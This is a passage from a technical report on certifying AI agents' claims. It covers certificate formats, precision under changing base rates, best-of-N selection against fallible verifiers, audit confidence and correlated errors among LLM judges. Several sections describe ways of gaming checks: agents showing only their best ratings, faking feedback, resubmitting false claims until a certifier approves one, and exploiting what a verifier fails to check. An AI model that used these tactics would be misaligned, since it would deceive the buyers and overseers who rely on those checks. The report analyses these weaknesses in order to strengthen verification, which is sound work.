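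### A sample certificate

A certificate for the inspection claim might look like this. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The supplier's northern plant (register number 4417) passed the safety inspection of 12 March 2026, on condition that it repair two fire doors |
| Scope | The inspection result only, not the repair or the plant's present condition |
| Evidence | Copy of the register entry, retrieved on 20 March 2026, with its hash |
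| Method and version | Register comparison, version 2.1; in testing it approved 630 of 700 true reports and 30 of 300 false ones |
| Rating | Likelihood ratio 9; probability 0.955 at a base rate of 0.70 |
| Issuer | The certifier's name and public key |
| Date | 20 March 2026 |
| Expiry | 20 June 2026 |
| Revocation address | Entry 88213 in the certifier's online list of withdrawn certificates |
| Signature | The certifier's digital signature over all the fields above |

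The method field shows the purchasing agent where the 9 comes from and how many cases it is based on. The version number matters because a new version may have different error rates. It also lets the certifier identify which certificates to review if it later discovers a fault in version 2.1.

The certificate has an expiry date because the purchasing agent needs to know whether the plant is safe now. It will always be true that the plant passed in March, but the certifier has to judge how long that result will remain useful.

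### What existing formats cover

*Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses certificates inside a team of cooperating agents. The system records what each agent did, what work remains, and what evidence justifies marking a piece of work as done. A certificate consists of an identifier, internal premises, external premises, a claim and an issuer. Internal premises refer to items already in the team's records, such as a tool's output. External premises refer to outside sources, whose authority and scope the application must declare.

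A certificate counts as valid if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is on file, and no valid certificate revokes or replaces it.
- Its issuer has authority to make this type of claim.
- Its internal premises are present and current.
- Its external premises satisfy the application's rules.
- Its claim passes the validation procedure that the application declared.

Certificates can depend on one another, but not in a circle. If a certificate about a plant relies on a register entry in a team's records and that entry goes out of date, the certificate stops being valid. Checking these dependencies is a much stronger test than checking a signature.

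The five-part record has no rating, expiry date or signature. Zhang and colleagues assume that the agents cooperate fully, so forgery isn't a concern. They acknowledge that correct results still depend on adequate validators. In tests with real language models, a team's final score was 0.667 with the full auditing system and 0.356 when the agents saw the same records but got no feedback. The system also diagnosed problems and screened proposed repairs, so not all of the improvement can be credited to the certificates. The agents also chose from a limited set of options, which is easier than open-ended work.

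Verifiable credentials are meant for parties that don't know each other. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025) sets out a common format for signed statements such as driving licences and degrees. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, adopted it as a Recommendation in May 2025. An issuer makes the credential, a holder keeps and presents it, and a verifier checks it. Every credential must name its type and issuer and have at least one mechanism that protects it against tampering. It may also include an end date and an entry for checking whether the issuer has revoked it.

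The format has no standard field for a reliability rating. According to a W3C overview, developers can define their own properties, so a certifier could add one for ratings, but relying agents would have to learn what each certifier's numbers mean. If the certifier enters "passed" as a property of the plant, it vouches that the plant passed. To assert only a rating, it should make the research agent's claim the subject of the credential and the rating, 0.955, a property of that claim.

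Sporny and colleagues specify how to verify that a credential is an authentic and current statement by its issuer, but let each verifier decide whether the statement is good enough for its purpose. A valid signature on the sample certificate would therefore show who issued the 0.955 but not whether it is right. A credential can also include an optional evidence field. An earlier draft, W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2023), explained that this field could help a verifier decide whether the claims are true enough to use.

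ERC-8004 standardises part of the procedure. Its validation registry is a record on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. In a later draft of the standard, hosted by Ethereum, an agent's owner or operator sends a request that names a validator and links to a file with the inputs and outputs to check. Only that validator can respond. It gives a number from 0 to 100 and can include a link to evidence. The registry records the validator, the agent, the number, an optional tag, the time of the last update and a hash that identifies the request.

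The draft lets validators use 0 for fail, 100 for pass and values in between for less clear-cut results, but doesn't define those intermediate values. An 80 could be a probability, a grade or the share of tests passed. The registry nevertheless has a function that averages different validators' responses. The draft also leaves it to others to decide how validators check and to set any rewards or penalties for them.

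The agent being examined chooses its own validator, which is a weakness. *ERC-8294*, a draft extension, warns that a single validator might take bribes or collude with the agent, and defines a way to use a network of validators instead.

There is little experience with the registry so far. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected ERC-8004 records from three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found no confirmed live deployment of the validation registry. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) leaves the registry out because the registry holds too little data.

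The table compares the three formats with the sample certificate.

| Field | Zhang and colleagues | Verifiable Credentials 2.0 | ERC-8004 validation registry (later draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Yes, in a declared form | Yes | In an outside file |
| Scope | Set by the application's rules | No standard field | No standard field |
| Evidence | Internal and external premises | Optional | Optional link |
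| Method and version | Set by the application's rules | No standard field | No standard field |
| Rating | None | No standard field | 0 to 100, meaning left open |
| Issuer | Yes | Required | Validator's address |
| Date | Not in the record | Optional start date | Time of last update |
| Expiry | None | Optional | None |
| Revocation | By another certificate | Optional status entry | Validator can send a new response |
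| Signature | None | Required protection against tampering | Registry accepts only the named validator |

### Ratings that an agent carries with it

An agent can also collect ratings from its past customers and show them to new ones. *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) calls this certified reputation and compares it to a job applicant's references. After each job, the agent asks its customer for a signed rating between −1 and +1. It stores the best ratings and presents them when a potential customer asks. The potential customer averages these ratings, giving recent ones more weight. For example, the weights can be set so that a five-day-old rating counts half as much as one from today.

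The method takes little time and effort because only two agents take part and neither has to search for former customers. Huynh and colleagues tested it in a simulation with 100 agents that provided a service and 500 that used it. Users that relied on their own experience needed more than 100 interactions to choose providers reasonably well. Even then, they did worse than users of certified reputation did after five interactions.

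All the agents in the simulation gave honest ratings, but Huynh and colleagues expected a rational agent to show only its best references. Certified reputation will therefore probably overstate how well an agent performs. Suppose ten customers rated the research agent on the same day, seven giving +1 and three giving −1. The average is 0.4, but it rises to 1 if the agent shows only the seven good ratings.

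Hiding the bad ratings also makes the result look more dependable. The model measures consistency as 1 minus half the average distance of the ratings from their mean. This is 0.58 for all ten ratings and 1 for the seven that remain. Having fewer ratings lowers the model's confidence, but going from ten to seven doesn't lower it enough to cancel the gain in consistency. A purchasing agent that knew the research agent had completed ten jobs could at least ask about the other three.

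ERC-8004's reputation registry avoids this problem by storing feedback in public. If a customer withdraws a rating, the registry marks it as withdrawn but doesn't delete it. The registry bars an agent's owner and operators from rating it, but they can open new accounts and pose as many satisfied customers. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of a feedback record at about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on BNB Smart Chain and Base.

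Groups of reviewers whose activity appeared coordinated made up 74% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59% on BNB Smart Chain and 91% on Base. Without their feedback, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base would have no valid ratings. Coordinated behaviour is not always proof of fraud, but the ratings are clearly cheap to fake. The feedback file has an optional field for proof of payment, which would help to show that a reviewer was a customer. Even so, an operator could pay its own agent from a second account and get most of the money back.

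## How the certifier's own errors limit what a certificate is worth

The sample certificate gives a probability of 0.955 at a base rate of 0.70. To see where this number comes from, suppose the certifier receives 1,000 inspection reports, of which 700 are true. It approves 90% of the true reports, which is 630, and 10% of the 300 false ones, which is 30. Of its 660 certificates, 630 are for true reports, or 95.5%. This share is the certifier's precision. In general,

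precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

The numerator is the share of all submitted claims that are both true and certified. The denominator is that share plus the share that are false but certified.

Precision depends on the base rate, so it can fall even if the certifier's error rates stay the same. Suppose new research agents start submitting reports, and only 20% of reports are now true. Out of 1,000 reports, the certifier approves 180 of the 200 true ones and 80 of the 800 false ones. Precision drops to 180/260, or 0.692.

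| Base rate | Certified reports that are true | Refused reports that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 70% | 95.5% | 21% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 50% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 92% |

In the last row, most of the certifier's refusals are mistakes. If 990 of 1,000 reports are true, the certifier wrongly refuses 99 of them and correctly refuses nine of the ten false ones.

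The buyer who saves $2,000 if the plant is safe and loses $40,000 if it isn't comes out ahead on average only if the probability that it is safe is above 0.952. This certifier's approval raises the probability that far only if at least 69% of submitted reports are true. The base rate is 70%, which leaves almost no margin.

A certifier can often detect a change in the base rate from the share of reports it approves. It approves 66% of reports when 70% are true, and 26% when 20% are true. Rearranging the arithmetic gives

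π = (share approved − f) / (t − f),

which for the second case is (0.26 − 0.10)/0.80, or 0.20. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. They point out that the raw share of approved answers overstates quality when most answers are wrong and understates it when most are right.

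Even a strict certifier can approve more incorrect conclusions than correct ones if few of the conclusions it checks are correct. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a preprint from the company Bud Ecosystem on AI systems that assess software security, gives an example with invented numbers. Only 1% of the conclusions that a system proposes are correct, and a checker approves 90% of the correct ones and 1% of the incorrect ones. Out of 10,000 conclusions, it approves 90 correct ones and 99 incorrect ones, so its precision is only 0.476, even though its false acceptance rate is a tenth of the supplier certifier's. Agents that search for rare things, such as fraud or serious software flaws, are likely to face this problem.

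### What a certificate does to the odds

Among certified claims, the ratio of true to false is πt to (1 − π)f. The odds that a certified claim is true are therefore

prior odds × (t / f).

The supplier's odds of 21 to 1 come from this calculation. At a base rate of 20%, a certificate changes the odds from 1 to 4 into 9 to 4, which is the probability of 0.692 given above. A refusal multiplies the odds by (1 − t)/(1 − f), which is one ninth here.

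The likelihood ratio therefore limits how much an approval can raise the confidence of an agent that has only the certifier's error rates to judge it by. Since t can't exceed 1, the ratio can't exceed 1/f, so a certifier should usually lower f to be more useful to cautious buyers. Raising t from 0.90 to 1 would only increase the ratio from 9 to 10, while halving f would double it to 18. If the base rate were 20% and t stayed at 0.90, the buyer with the 0.952 threshold would need a certifier with an f of about 1.1% or less.

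The true acceptance rate also affects how often honest suppliers get certificates. A certifier that approved 9% of true reports and 1% of false ones would still have a ratio of 9, so its certificates would be equally good evidence. But it would refuse 91% of true reports, leaving the buyer few certified reports to choose from.

Some automated graders are much weaker than the certifier in the example. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed published verdicts from eight language models on answers to 500 mathematics problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of the correct answers but also 50.7% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. At a base rate of 70%, approval from such a judge would raise the probability that an answer is correct to 0.81, well short of what the buyer needs. Better models or more careful instructions might improve the judges' accuracy.

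### Can a claim be more reliable than its certifier?

Certified reports can be more reliable than their certifier. In the supplier example, the certifier gives the right verdict on 900 of 1,000 reports, so it is 90% reliable, but 95.5% of the reports it certifies are true. The certifier's figure is lower because it also counts refusals, only 79% of which are right.

Certified claims can also be less reliable than the certifier. Suppose 20% of submitted claims are true and the certifier gives the right verdict on 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones. Only 69% of the claims it certifies are then true. The two figures match if exactly half of the submitted claims are true and the certifier is equally good at recognising true and false ones.

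The intuition is partly right, though, because a certifier can't pass on information that it never had. Information theory has a precise version of this, the data-processing inequality. Let T be whether the claim is true, E the evidence that the certifier collected, and R the rating. The certifier works out R from E alone, so someone who already knows E learns nothing more about T from R. In that case

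I(T; R) ≤ I(T; E).

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality follows from writing the information that E and R together carry about T in two ways:

I(T; E, R) = I(T; E) + I(T; R | E)

I(T; E, R) = I(T; R) + I(T; E | R)

The term I(T; R | E) is zero because R adds no information about T for someone who already knows E. So I(T; E) equals I(T; R) plus a term that can't be negative.

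In the supplier example, a buyer who knows only the base rate has 0.88 bits of uncertainty about a report (a coin toss has 1 bit). The certifier's verdict reduces this to 0.43 bits on average, so it carries about 0.46 bits of information. The evidence behind the verdict must carry at least as much.

A better certifier can't make up for poor evidence. Suppose every false report concerns a plant that failed its inspection, and the inspectorate's clerks record 4% of failures as passes but make no other mistakes. A certifier that reads the register perfectly then has a t of 1 and an f of 0.04, for a likelihood ratio of 25. Replacing its language model with a more capable one won't raise the ratio. To do that, the certifier would need other evidence, such as the inspector's original notes.

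A rating often carries much less information than the evidence behind it. A register entry that matches the report on plant number, date and address gets the same "pass" as one that matches only on the supplier's name. If the certificate includes a copy of the entry, as the sample certificate does, a careful buyer can see how strong the match is.

The inequality limits only what the rating can add, so the buyer can still learn more from other sources. Suppose an insurer sends its own engineer to the plant and then renews the plant's cover. Suppose also that renewal is four times as likely if the plant passed its inspection as if it failed. If the insurer's mistakes are unrelated to the certifier's, the odds rise from 21 to 1 to 84 to 1, a probability of 0.988. But if the insurer only looked up the same register entry, its decision adds little or nothing.

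### Searching for a claim that passes

So far, each claim has gone to the certifier once, and nobody has tried again after a rejection. Suppose instead that the purchasing agent asks for any supplier whose plant has passed inspection. The research agent proposes suppliers one at a time until the certifier approves one.

Developers use the same procedure to get better answers from language models. A model produces many candidate answers, and a verifier, such as a set of software tests or another model, chooses among them. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that most research on choosing the best of many answers assumes the verifier is accurate, although real verifiers rarely are. For example, software tests miss unusual inputs.

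Iyengar derives a formula for the chance of ending up with a correct answer. Let p be the probability that a new candidate is correct. The verifier accepts a candidate with probability

s = pt + (1 − p)f.

If there are N candidates, it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. An accepted candidate is correct with probability pt/s, so the overall chance of success is

(pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

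The second factor approaches 1 as N grows. The first is the precision formula with p in place of π, and it doesn't change with N. Success therefore levels off at the verifier's precision.

The table shows what happens if one proposed supplier in five has really passed and the certifier has its usual error rates.

| Suppliers proposed | Chance that at least one has passed | Chance of choosing one that has passed |
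|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 5 | 67% | 54% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% |
| 20 | 99% | 69% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 69% |

After about 20 proposals, the list almost certainly contains a suitable supplier, but the agent still chooses an unsuitable one nearly a third of the time. Approving more candidates wouldn't help, because each approved candidate is equally likely to be suitable.

The formula assumes that the system chooses at random among accepted candidates and that a search with none counts as a failure. It also assumes that, for a given problem, each candidate is independent of the others. This won't be true if the research agent keeps proposing near-duplicates, such as several subsidiaries that use the same plant.

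Picking out a correct answer can be much harder than producing one. Iyengar used 10,000 answers by the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 128 problems from MATH, a set of mathematics problems. At least one answer was correct for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only about 43%. A majority vote doesn't accept or reject individual answers, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly, but it leaves the same kind of gap between producing a correct answer and selecting it.

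Iyengar applies the formula in SPLIT, a planning method that uses a small labelled sample to work out how to divide a budget between producing answers and checking them. SPLIT's forecasts were not always better than simple curve-fitting. For programming problems with real tests, they were off by 2.1 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for a fitted curve. They did much better with a simulated verifier, and worse when the system chose the answer with the highest score. The derivation supports the ceiling more strongly than these forecasts do.

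### Why later successes are less trustworthy

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false acceptances limit the gains from generating answers until a verifier accepts one, regardless of the computing budget. They used the small set of tests in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, as the verifier, then used a much larger set to check which accepted programs were correct. If a weak model's accepted programs are correct less often than a strong model's first attempts, the weak model can't catch up by making more attempts.

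The paper also found that the more attempts the model needed to get a program accepted, the more likely that program was to be wrong. This is because the model solves the easy problems in its first few attempts, so the ones it is still attempting later are mostly hard. Retrying a problem doesn't make the model worse at it.

The figures Stroebl and colleagues give for Llama 3.1 8B show how strong this effect can be. In their simplified version, 58% of problems are easy, and the model gets each right 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it gets each right 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program accepted on the first attempt is therefore correct with probability 84%. That probability falls to 58% if the tests first accept a program on the second attempt, and to 42% if they first accept one on the third.

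Experts found the same pattern when they checked mathematical solutions. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier accepted a solution, then had experts re-examine a random sample of the accepted solutions. The experts judged 28% of them wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. The researchers were particularly concerned about solutions that reach the right final answer by faulty reasoning, which a verifier that only compares answers will accept.

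The best number of attempts depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In one experiment, Stroebl and colleagues counted a correct program as a gain of 1 and a wrong program that passed the tests as a loss of up to 8, ignoring computing costs. With a loss of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models from the Llama-3.1 and Code Llama families. In their theoretical model, with a loss of 10, the best number was zero for almost every language model.

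The buyer loses 20 times as much on an unsafe plant as it gains on a safe one. The results for programs don't transfer directly to inspection reports, but the buyer has good reason to ask how many candidates the certifier refused before it approved this one. If the research agent had to go through 15 suppliers, the region may have few safe plants, and the base rate of 70% is probably too high.

### Resubmitting the same claim

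A producer can also resubmit the same claim until it passes. Each resubmission of a false claim gives the certifier another chance to approve it by mistake. If the certifier approves a false claim with probability f and a true claim with probability t on each attempt, and its verdicts on the same claim are independent, the probability of at least one approval in n attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^n for a false claim and 1 − (1 − t)^n for a true one.

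| Attempts allowed | True reports certified | False reports certified | Precision | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.955 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 99% | 19% | 0.924 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 27% | 0.896 | 3.7 |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 41% | 0.851 | 2.4 |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 65% | 0.782 | 1.5 |

Allowing even a second attempt puts precision below the buyer's threshold of 0.952. With unlimited attempts, every report eventually gets a certificate and precision falls to the base rate of 0.70, so the certificate is worthless.

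The damage comes from hiding the refusals. Suppose the buyer knows that the certifier refused a report once and then approved it. The refusal divides the odds by nine and the approval multiplies them by nine, so the probability returns to 0.70. After two refusals and an approval, it is only 0.21. A buyer who sees only the final certificate would put it at 0.955 in both cases.

In practice, verdicts on the same claim are rarely independent. If a certifier always gives the same verdict on the same input, as a program that compares register numbers does, resubmitting a claim doesn't make a false certificate more likely. Language models fall between giving independent verdicts and always repeating themselves, since Iyengar found that an answer that fools a judge once tends to fool it again. But a producer may be able to get a fresh verdict by rewording the claim or citing a different source.

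The certifier can prevent most of this by keeping a record of every claim it has examined. When the same plant, inspection and date come up again, it can return the first verdict unless the producer has new evidence. It could also state on the certificate how many times it examined the claim. Neither measure works if the producer can go to another certifier that doesn't know about the refusals.

### How accurately anyone can know the error rate

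All of these calculations treat the certifier's error rates as known. In practice, someone has to estimate them from a sample. Suppose auditors pick 300 certificates at random, investigate the claims, and find that all 300 are true. This doesn't show that the certifier never certifies a false claim. If a share q of its certificates were for false claims, the probability of finding none in 300 would be

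(1 − q)^300.

A certifier with q = 1%, or one false certificate in a hundred, would pass such an audit 4.9% of the time, about one time in twenty. Passing the audit therefore supports only the conclusion, with 95% confidence, that the share of false certificates is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on that share at this confidence level is 3/n after n certificates without an error.

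| Certificates audited, all true | Share of false certificates, upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 62 | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An audit that finds no errors in 62 certificates is enough for the buyer with the 0.952 threshold, who can accept up to 4.8% false certificates. The certifier in the running example would probably fail this audit, because 4.5% of its certificates are for false reports. Its precision of 0.955 exceeds the buyer's threshold by so little that auditors would have to examine about 25,000 certificates to confirm the difference.

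The share of certified claims that are false also differs from f, which is the share of false claims that the certifier approves. With a base rate of 70% and a t of 0.90, an f of about 2% makes 1% of certificates false. If the base rate then fell to 20%, the same f would make nearly 9% of them false. A good audit result is therefore not much help once the mix of submitted claims has changed.

The sample certificate bases its f of 10% on a test in which the certifier approved 30 of 300 false reports. A 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 7% to 14%. The interval makes a large difference to the buyer:

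| False acceptance rate | Precision | Buyer's average result per purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.968 | Gain of $645 |
| 10% | 0.955 | Gain of $91 |
| 14% | 0.938 | Loss of $625 |

With this test alone, the buyer can't tell whether relying on the certificate will make or lose money. The buyer could ask for a larger test, or use the certificate only for purchases where a mistake costs less.

Lee and colleagues recommend confidence intervals that account for both uncertainty about the judge's error rates and the limited number of answers it graded. In one of their examples, a judge wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. Even if it grades an unlimited number of answers, people must label about 200 more to get the interval for the share of correct answers under 10 percentage points wide.

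These figures also assume that the auditors make no mistakes. When Rao and colleagues had two language models re-examine solutions, the models found only between a quarter and about half as many wrong solutions as the human experts did.

### Why error rates may not apply to other claims

The base rate can change from month to month, but it may be possible to measure t and f once and reuse them, because they describe how the certifier handles true claims and false ones. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the share of correct answers changes, provided that the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. For the supplier's certifier, this condition would mean that new false reports are about as hard to detect as the ones in its test, and new true reports about as easy to confirm.

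*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this assumption can fail. Two language models answered exam questions in several subjects, and other models judged the answers. Fiedler measured each judge by t − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. The table gives the results for one judge, Gemma 4 31B.

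| Subject | Judging answers by Gemma 3 12B | Judging answers by Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The judge was much better at mathematics than at biology, and in biology it judged one model's answers much better than the other's. The samples were fairly small, and the 0.18 has a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.34, but even 0.34 is well below the other three figures.

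A certifier with such a low t − f also can't estimate the base rate reliably from its approvals, because the formula divides by t − f. An error of one percentage point in the share approved changes the estimated base rate by 1.25 points for the supplier's certifier, but by about 5.5 points when t − f is 0.18. Using one model's error rates for another can be worse still. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, doing so made the more accurate model look clearly less accurate.

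An average can hide the same problem within a single kind of claim. Suppose half the inspection reports come from a country with a detailed register, where the certifier approves 2% of false reports, and half from a country with a poor one, where it approves 18%. The certifier's overall f is 10%. If 70% of reports are true in both countries and t is the same, precision is 0.991 in the first country and 0.921 in the second. The buyer should accept certificates for plants in the first country and refuse them in the second, but if certificates give only the overall rate, it would accept both.

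The share of wrong outputs that the certifier accepts, f, can also change when the producer changes. On one set of programming problems, Iyengar found that the same tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early and fairly weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Presumably a stronger model's mistakes are subtler, so simple tests miss more of them.

This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that accepted programs from weaker models were more often wrong, because weaker models write many more wrong programs. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program. If wrong programs pass at the two rates given earlier, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's, even though the strong model's wrong programs are far more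 likely to pass.

If the research agent's operator switches to a more capable model, the agent's reports may become more reliable while the certificate adds less to them. The certifier would have to remeasure its own error rates to know how much less.

Producers can also learn what the certifier fails to check. A dishonest producer that notices the certifier doesn't compare inspection dates can submit results from years ago, and the certifier may approve nearly all of them, although f was only 10% in testing. Testing on a fixed set of existing reports can't reveal this, because nobody wrote those reports to exploit the certifier's weaknesses.

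*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* gives a rule for limiting errors over many decisions. If the chance of approving a false claim is at most α at each decision, whatever happened before, then the chance of approving at least one false claim in N decisions is at most N × α. The decisions don't have to be independent. By this rule, an α of 0.05% keeps the overall risk for 100 submissions to at most 5%. In the running example, the risk per submission is 3%, so 100 submissions produce three false certificates on average.

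The difficult condition is "whatever happened before", because it includes everything a producer has learned from earlier verdicts. The paper acknowledges that a good average on a fixed test set doesn't show that this condition is met. A certifier that can't show its error rate holds against producers who adapt should treat the 5% as a target rather than a guarantee.

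## When several certifiers vouch for the same claim

If one certificate isn't enough, the purchasing agent can look for a second. Suppose only 20% of submitted reports are true, so that one certificate raises the probability that a report is true to 0.692. Suppose also that a second certifier has the same error rates as the first, and that the two make their mistakes independently. Out of 1,000 reports, both approve 162 of the 200 true ones and 8 of the 800 false ones. A report with both certificates is true with probability 162/170, or 0.953, just above the 0.952 that the buyer needs.

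If the second certifier copies the first, both approve the same 180 true reports and 80 false ones, and the probability that an approved report is true stays at 0.692.

Most pairs of certifiers will fall between these extremes. Suppose a pair jointly approves 85% of true reports and 5% of false ones. Then 170 true reports and 40 false ones get two certificates, so a report with two certificates has a 0.810 probability of being true. Each certifier still approves 90% of true reports and 10% of false ones on its own, so the problem can't be detected from either one's record alone.

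In general, the agent should multiply its prior odds by

(probability that both approve a true claim) / (probability that both approve a false claim).

This is 81 for the independent certifiers and 17 for the last pair. In the last pair, the first certificate contributes a factor of 9, so the second contributes a factor of only 17/9, or about 1.9.

Researchers often measure dependence by the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err on the same items. It is 0.44 for the last pair. The table shows how the correlation affects two certifiers with the usual error rates.

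| Correlation between errors | False reports that both approve, out of 800 | Probability that a report with both certificates is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.953 |
| 0.2 | 22 | 0.881 |
| 0.4 | 37 | 0.821 |
| 0.6 | 51 | 0.771 |
| 1 | 80 | 0.692 |

Even a correlation of 0.2 leaves the buyer well short of its threshold.

A refusal from the second certifier cancels the first one's approval, just as it does when a single certifier examines a report twice. A buyer who sees only the approval won't know about the refusal, so it matters whether a producer can choose the most favourable certifier.

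### Why certifiers make the same mistakes

Certifiers may rely on the same source. In the earlier example of a register with 4% of failures recorded as passes, every certifier that reads the register without error approves the same false reports. Ten certificates together then have a likelihood ratio of 25, the same as one certificate, so at a base rate of 20% the probability that the claim is true can't rise above 0.862.

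Certifiers may also use the same language model, or different models trained on similar text. Two such certifiers could both overlook the words "subject to a fire-door repair", or both confuse two plants with similar names.

Finally, one certifier may read the other's rating. If the second certifier copies the first one's rating half the time and judges independently otherwise, the probability after two certificates is 0.795. Suppose instead that the second certifier finds independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, multiplies this by the first certifier's 9, and publishes a ratio of 81. That ratio correctly summarizes all the evidence, but a buyer who multiplies it by the first certificate's 9 counts that certificate twice and arrives at a probability of 0.995 instead of 0.953. Certifiers can prevent this by recording their verdicts before they look at anyone else's and publishing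 a ratio for their own evidence alone.

### One report that arrives by two routes

The same double counting can happen with a single certificate. Suppose the research agent's report reaches the purchasing agent through the supplier profile and through a trade bulletin that copied it, and both copies carry the certificate. If the purchasing agent treats them as separate reports and multiplies the odds by 9 twice, it gets a probability of 0.953 and buys. The evidence supports only 0.692, at which each purchase loses about $10,900 on average.

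A provenance record, which lists where a claim came from and which agents changed it, can reveal the mistake. The purchasing agent traces each copy back, finds that both lead to the same report, and counts it once. If the bulletin's agent also telephoned the plant, the call is new evidence and deserves some weight of its own. Support is corroboration only if it doesn't depend on the first source, and this applies to whole chains of agents as well as to single sources.

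The evidence fields of two certificates can be compared in a similar way. If they contain the same hash, both certifiers used the same copy of the register entry. Different hashes prove much less, because two certifiers that download the same page on different days may store slightly different files. If the bulletin doesn't name its source, the purchasing agent can't see the common origin and shouldn't assume there isn't one.

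### Condorcet's jury theorem

The case for asking many judges goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. It assumes that an odd number of voters choose independently between two answers, and that each is right with the same probability, which is above one half. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of voters grows, and this probability approaches 1. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90%.

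The independence assumption fails for language models. Suppose nine judges are each right 70% of the time, but five claims in seven are easy and the rest are hard. Each judge gets 90% of the easy claims right and 20% of the hard ones. The majority gets nearly all the easy claims right and about 98% of the hard ones wrong. Its overall accuracy is 72%, barely better than a single judge's 70%. On the hard claims, each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding judges makes the majority worse.

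### When a majority vote lowers precision

In the paper on SPLIT, Iyengar derives the exact condition under which repeated judgements make accepted answers less trustworthy. Let t₁ and f₁ be the probabilities that a single judgement accepts a correct answer and a wrong one, and let t_k and f_k be the same probabilities for a majority of k judgements. The majority has lower precision than a single judgement if

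f_k / f₁ > t_k / t₁.

Voting does harm if it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones, so a rise in false acceptances alone doesn't make it harmful.

In Iyengar's example, 40% of answers are correct. Judges always accept 90% of the correct answers and never accept the other 10%, so t is 90% however many times they vote. Of the wrong answers, 60% are plausible, and each judgement accepts them with probability 0.75. The other 40% are poor, and each judgement accepts them with probability 0.05. With a single judgement, f is therefore 47%. As the number of judgements grows, a majority vote becomes almost certain to accept the plausible wrong answers and reject the poor ones, so f rises towards 60%.

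| Judgements | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 0.561 |
| 3 | 51% | 0.541 |
| 9 | 57% | 0.513 |
| Unlimited | 60% | 0.500 |

Voting can also help when the wrong answers stay the same. If each judgement accepted every correct answer with probability 0.6, a majority vote over many judgements would accept all of the correct answers, and precision would rise from 0.460 to 0.526.

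Iyengar then tested the condition on the eight language-model judges mentioned earlier, using the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500. Of the 11,015 wrong answers, a third were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had accepted wrong answers independently at their average rate, the share would have been about 15%. Going from one judgement to a majority of nine increased the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of correct answers by 2.6%, so the condition held. Precision fell on 61% of the problems, but the average over all problems hardly changed, so the practical damage was small.

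The effect did not appear on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where nine judgements reduced acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of correct ones by 7%. Average precision rose from 0.569 to 0.638. A buyer therefore can't tell whether more judges will help or hurt without testing them on the kind of claim it cares about.

### How often language models err together

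*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39.

Kohli converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges with a formula from survey statistics. For k judges with an average error correlation of ρ, it is

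k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more such judges would never raise that number above about 2.6. The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of the items, while the best single model was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

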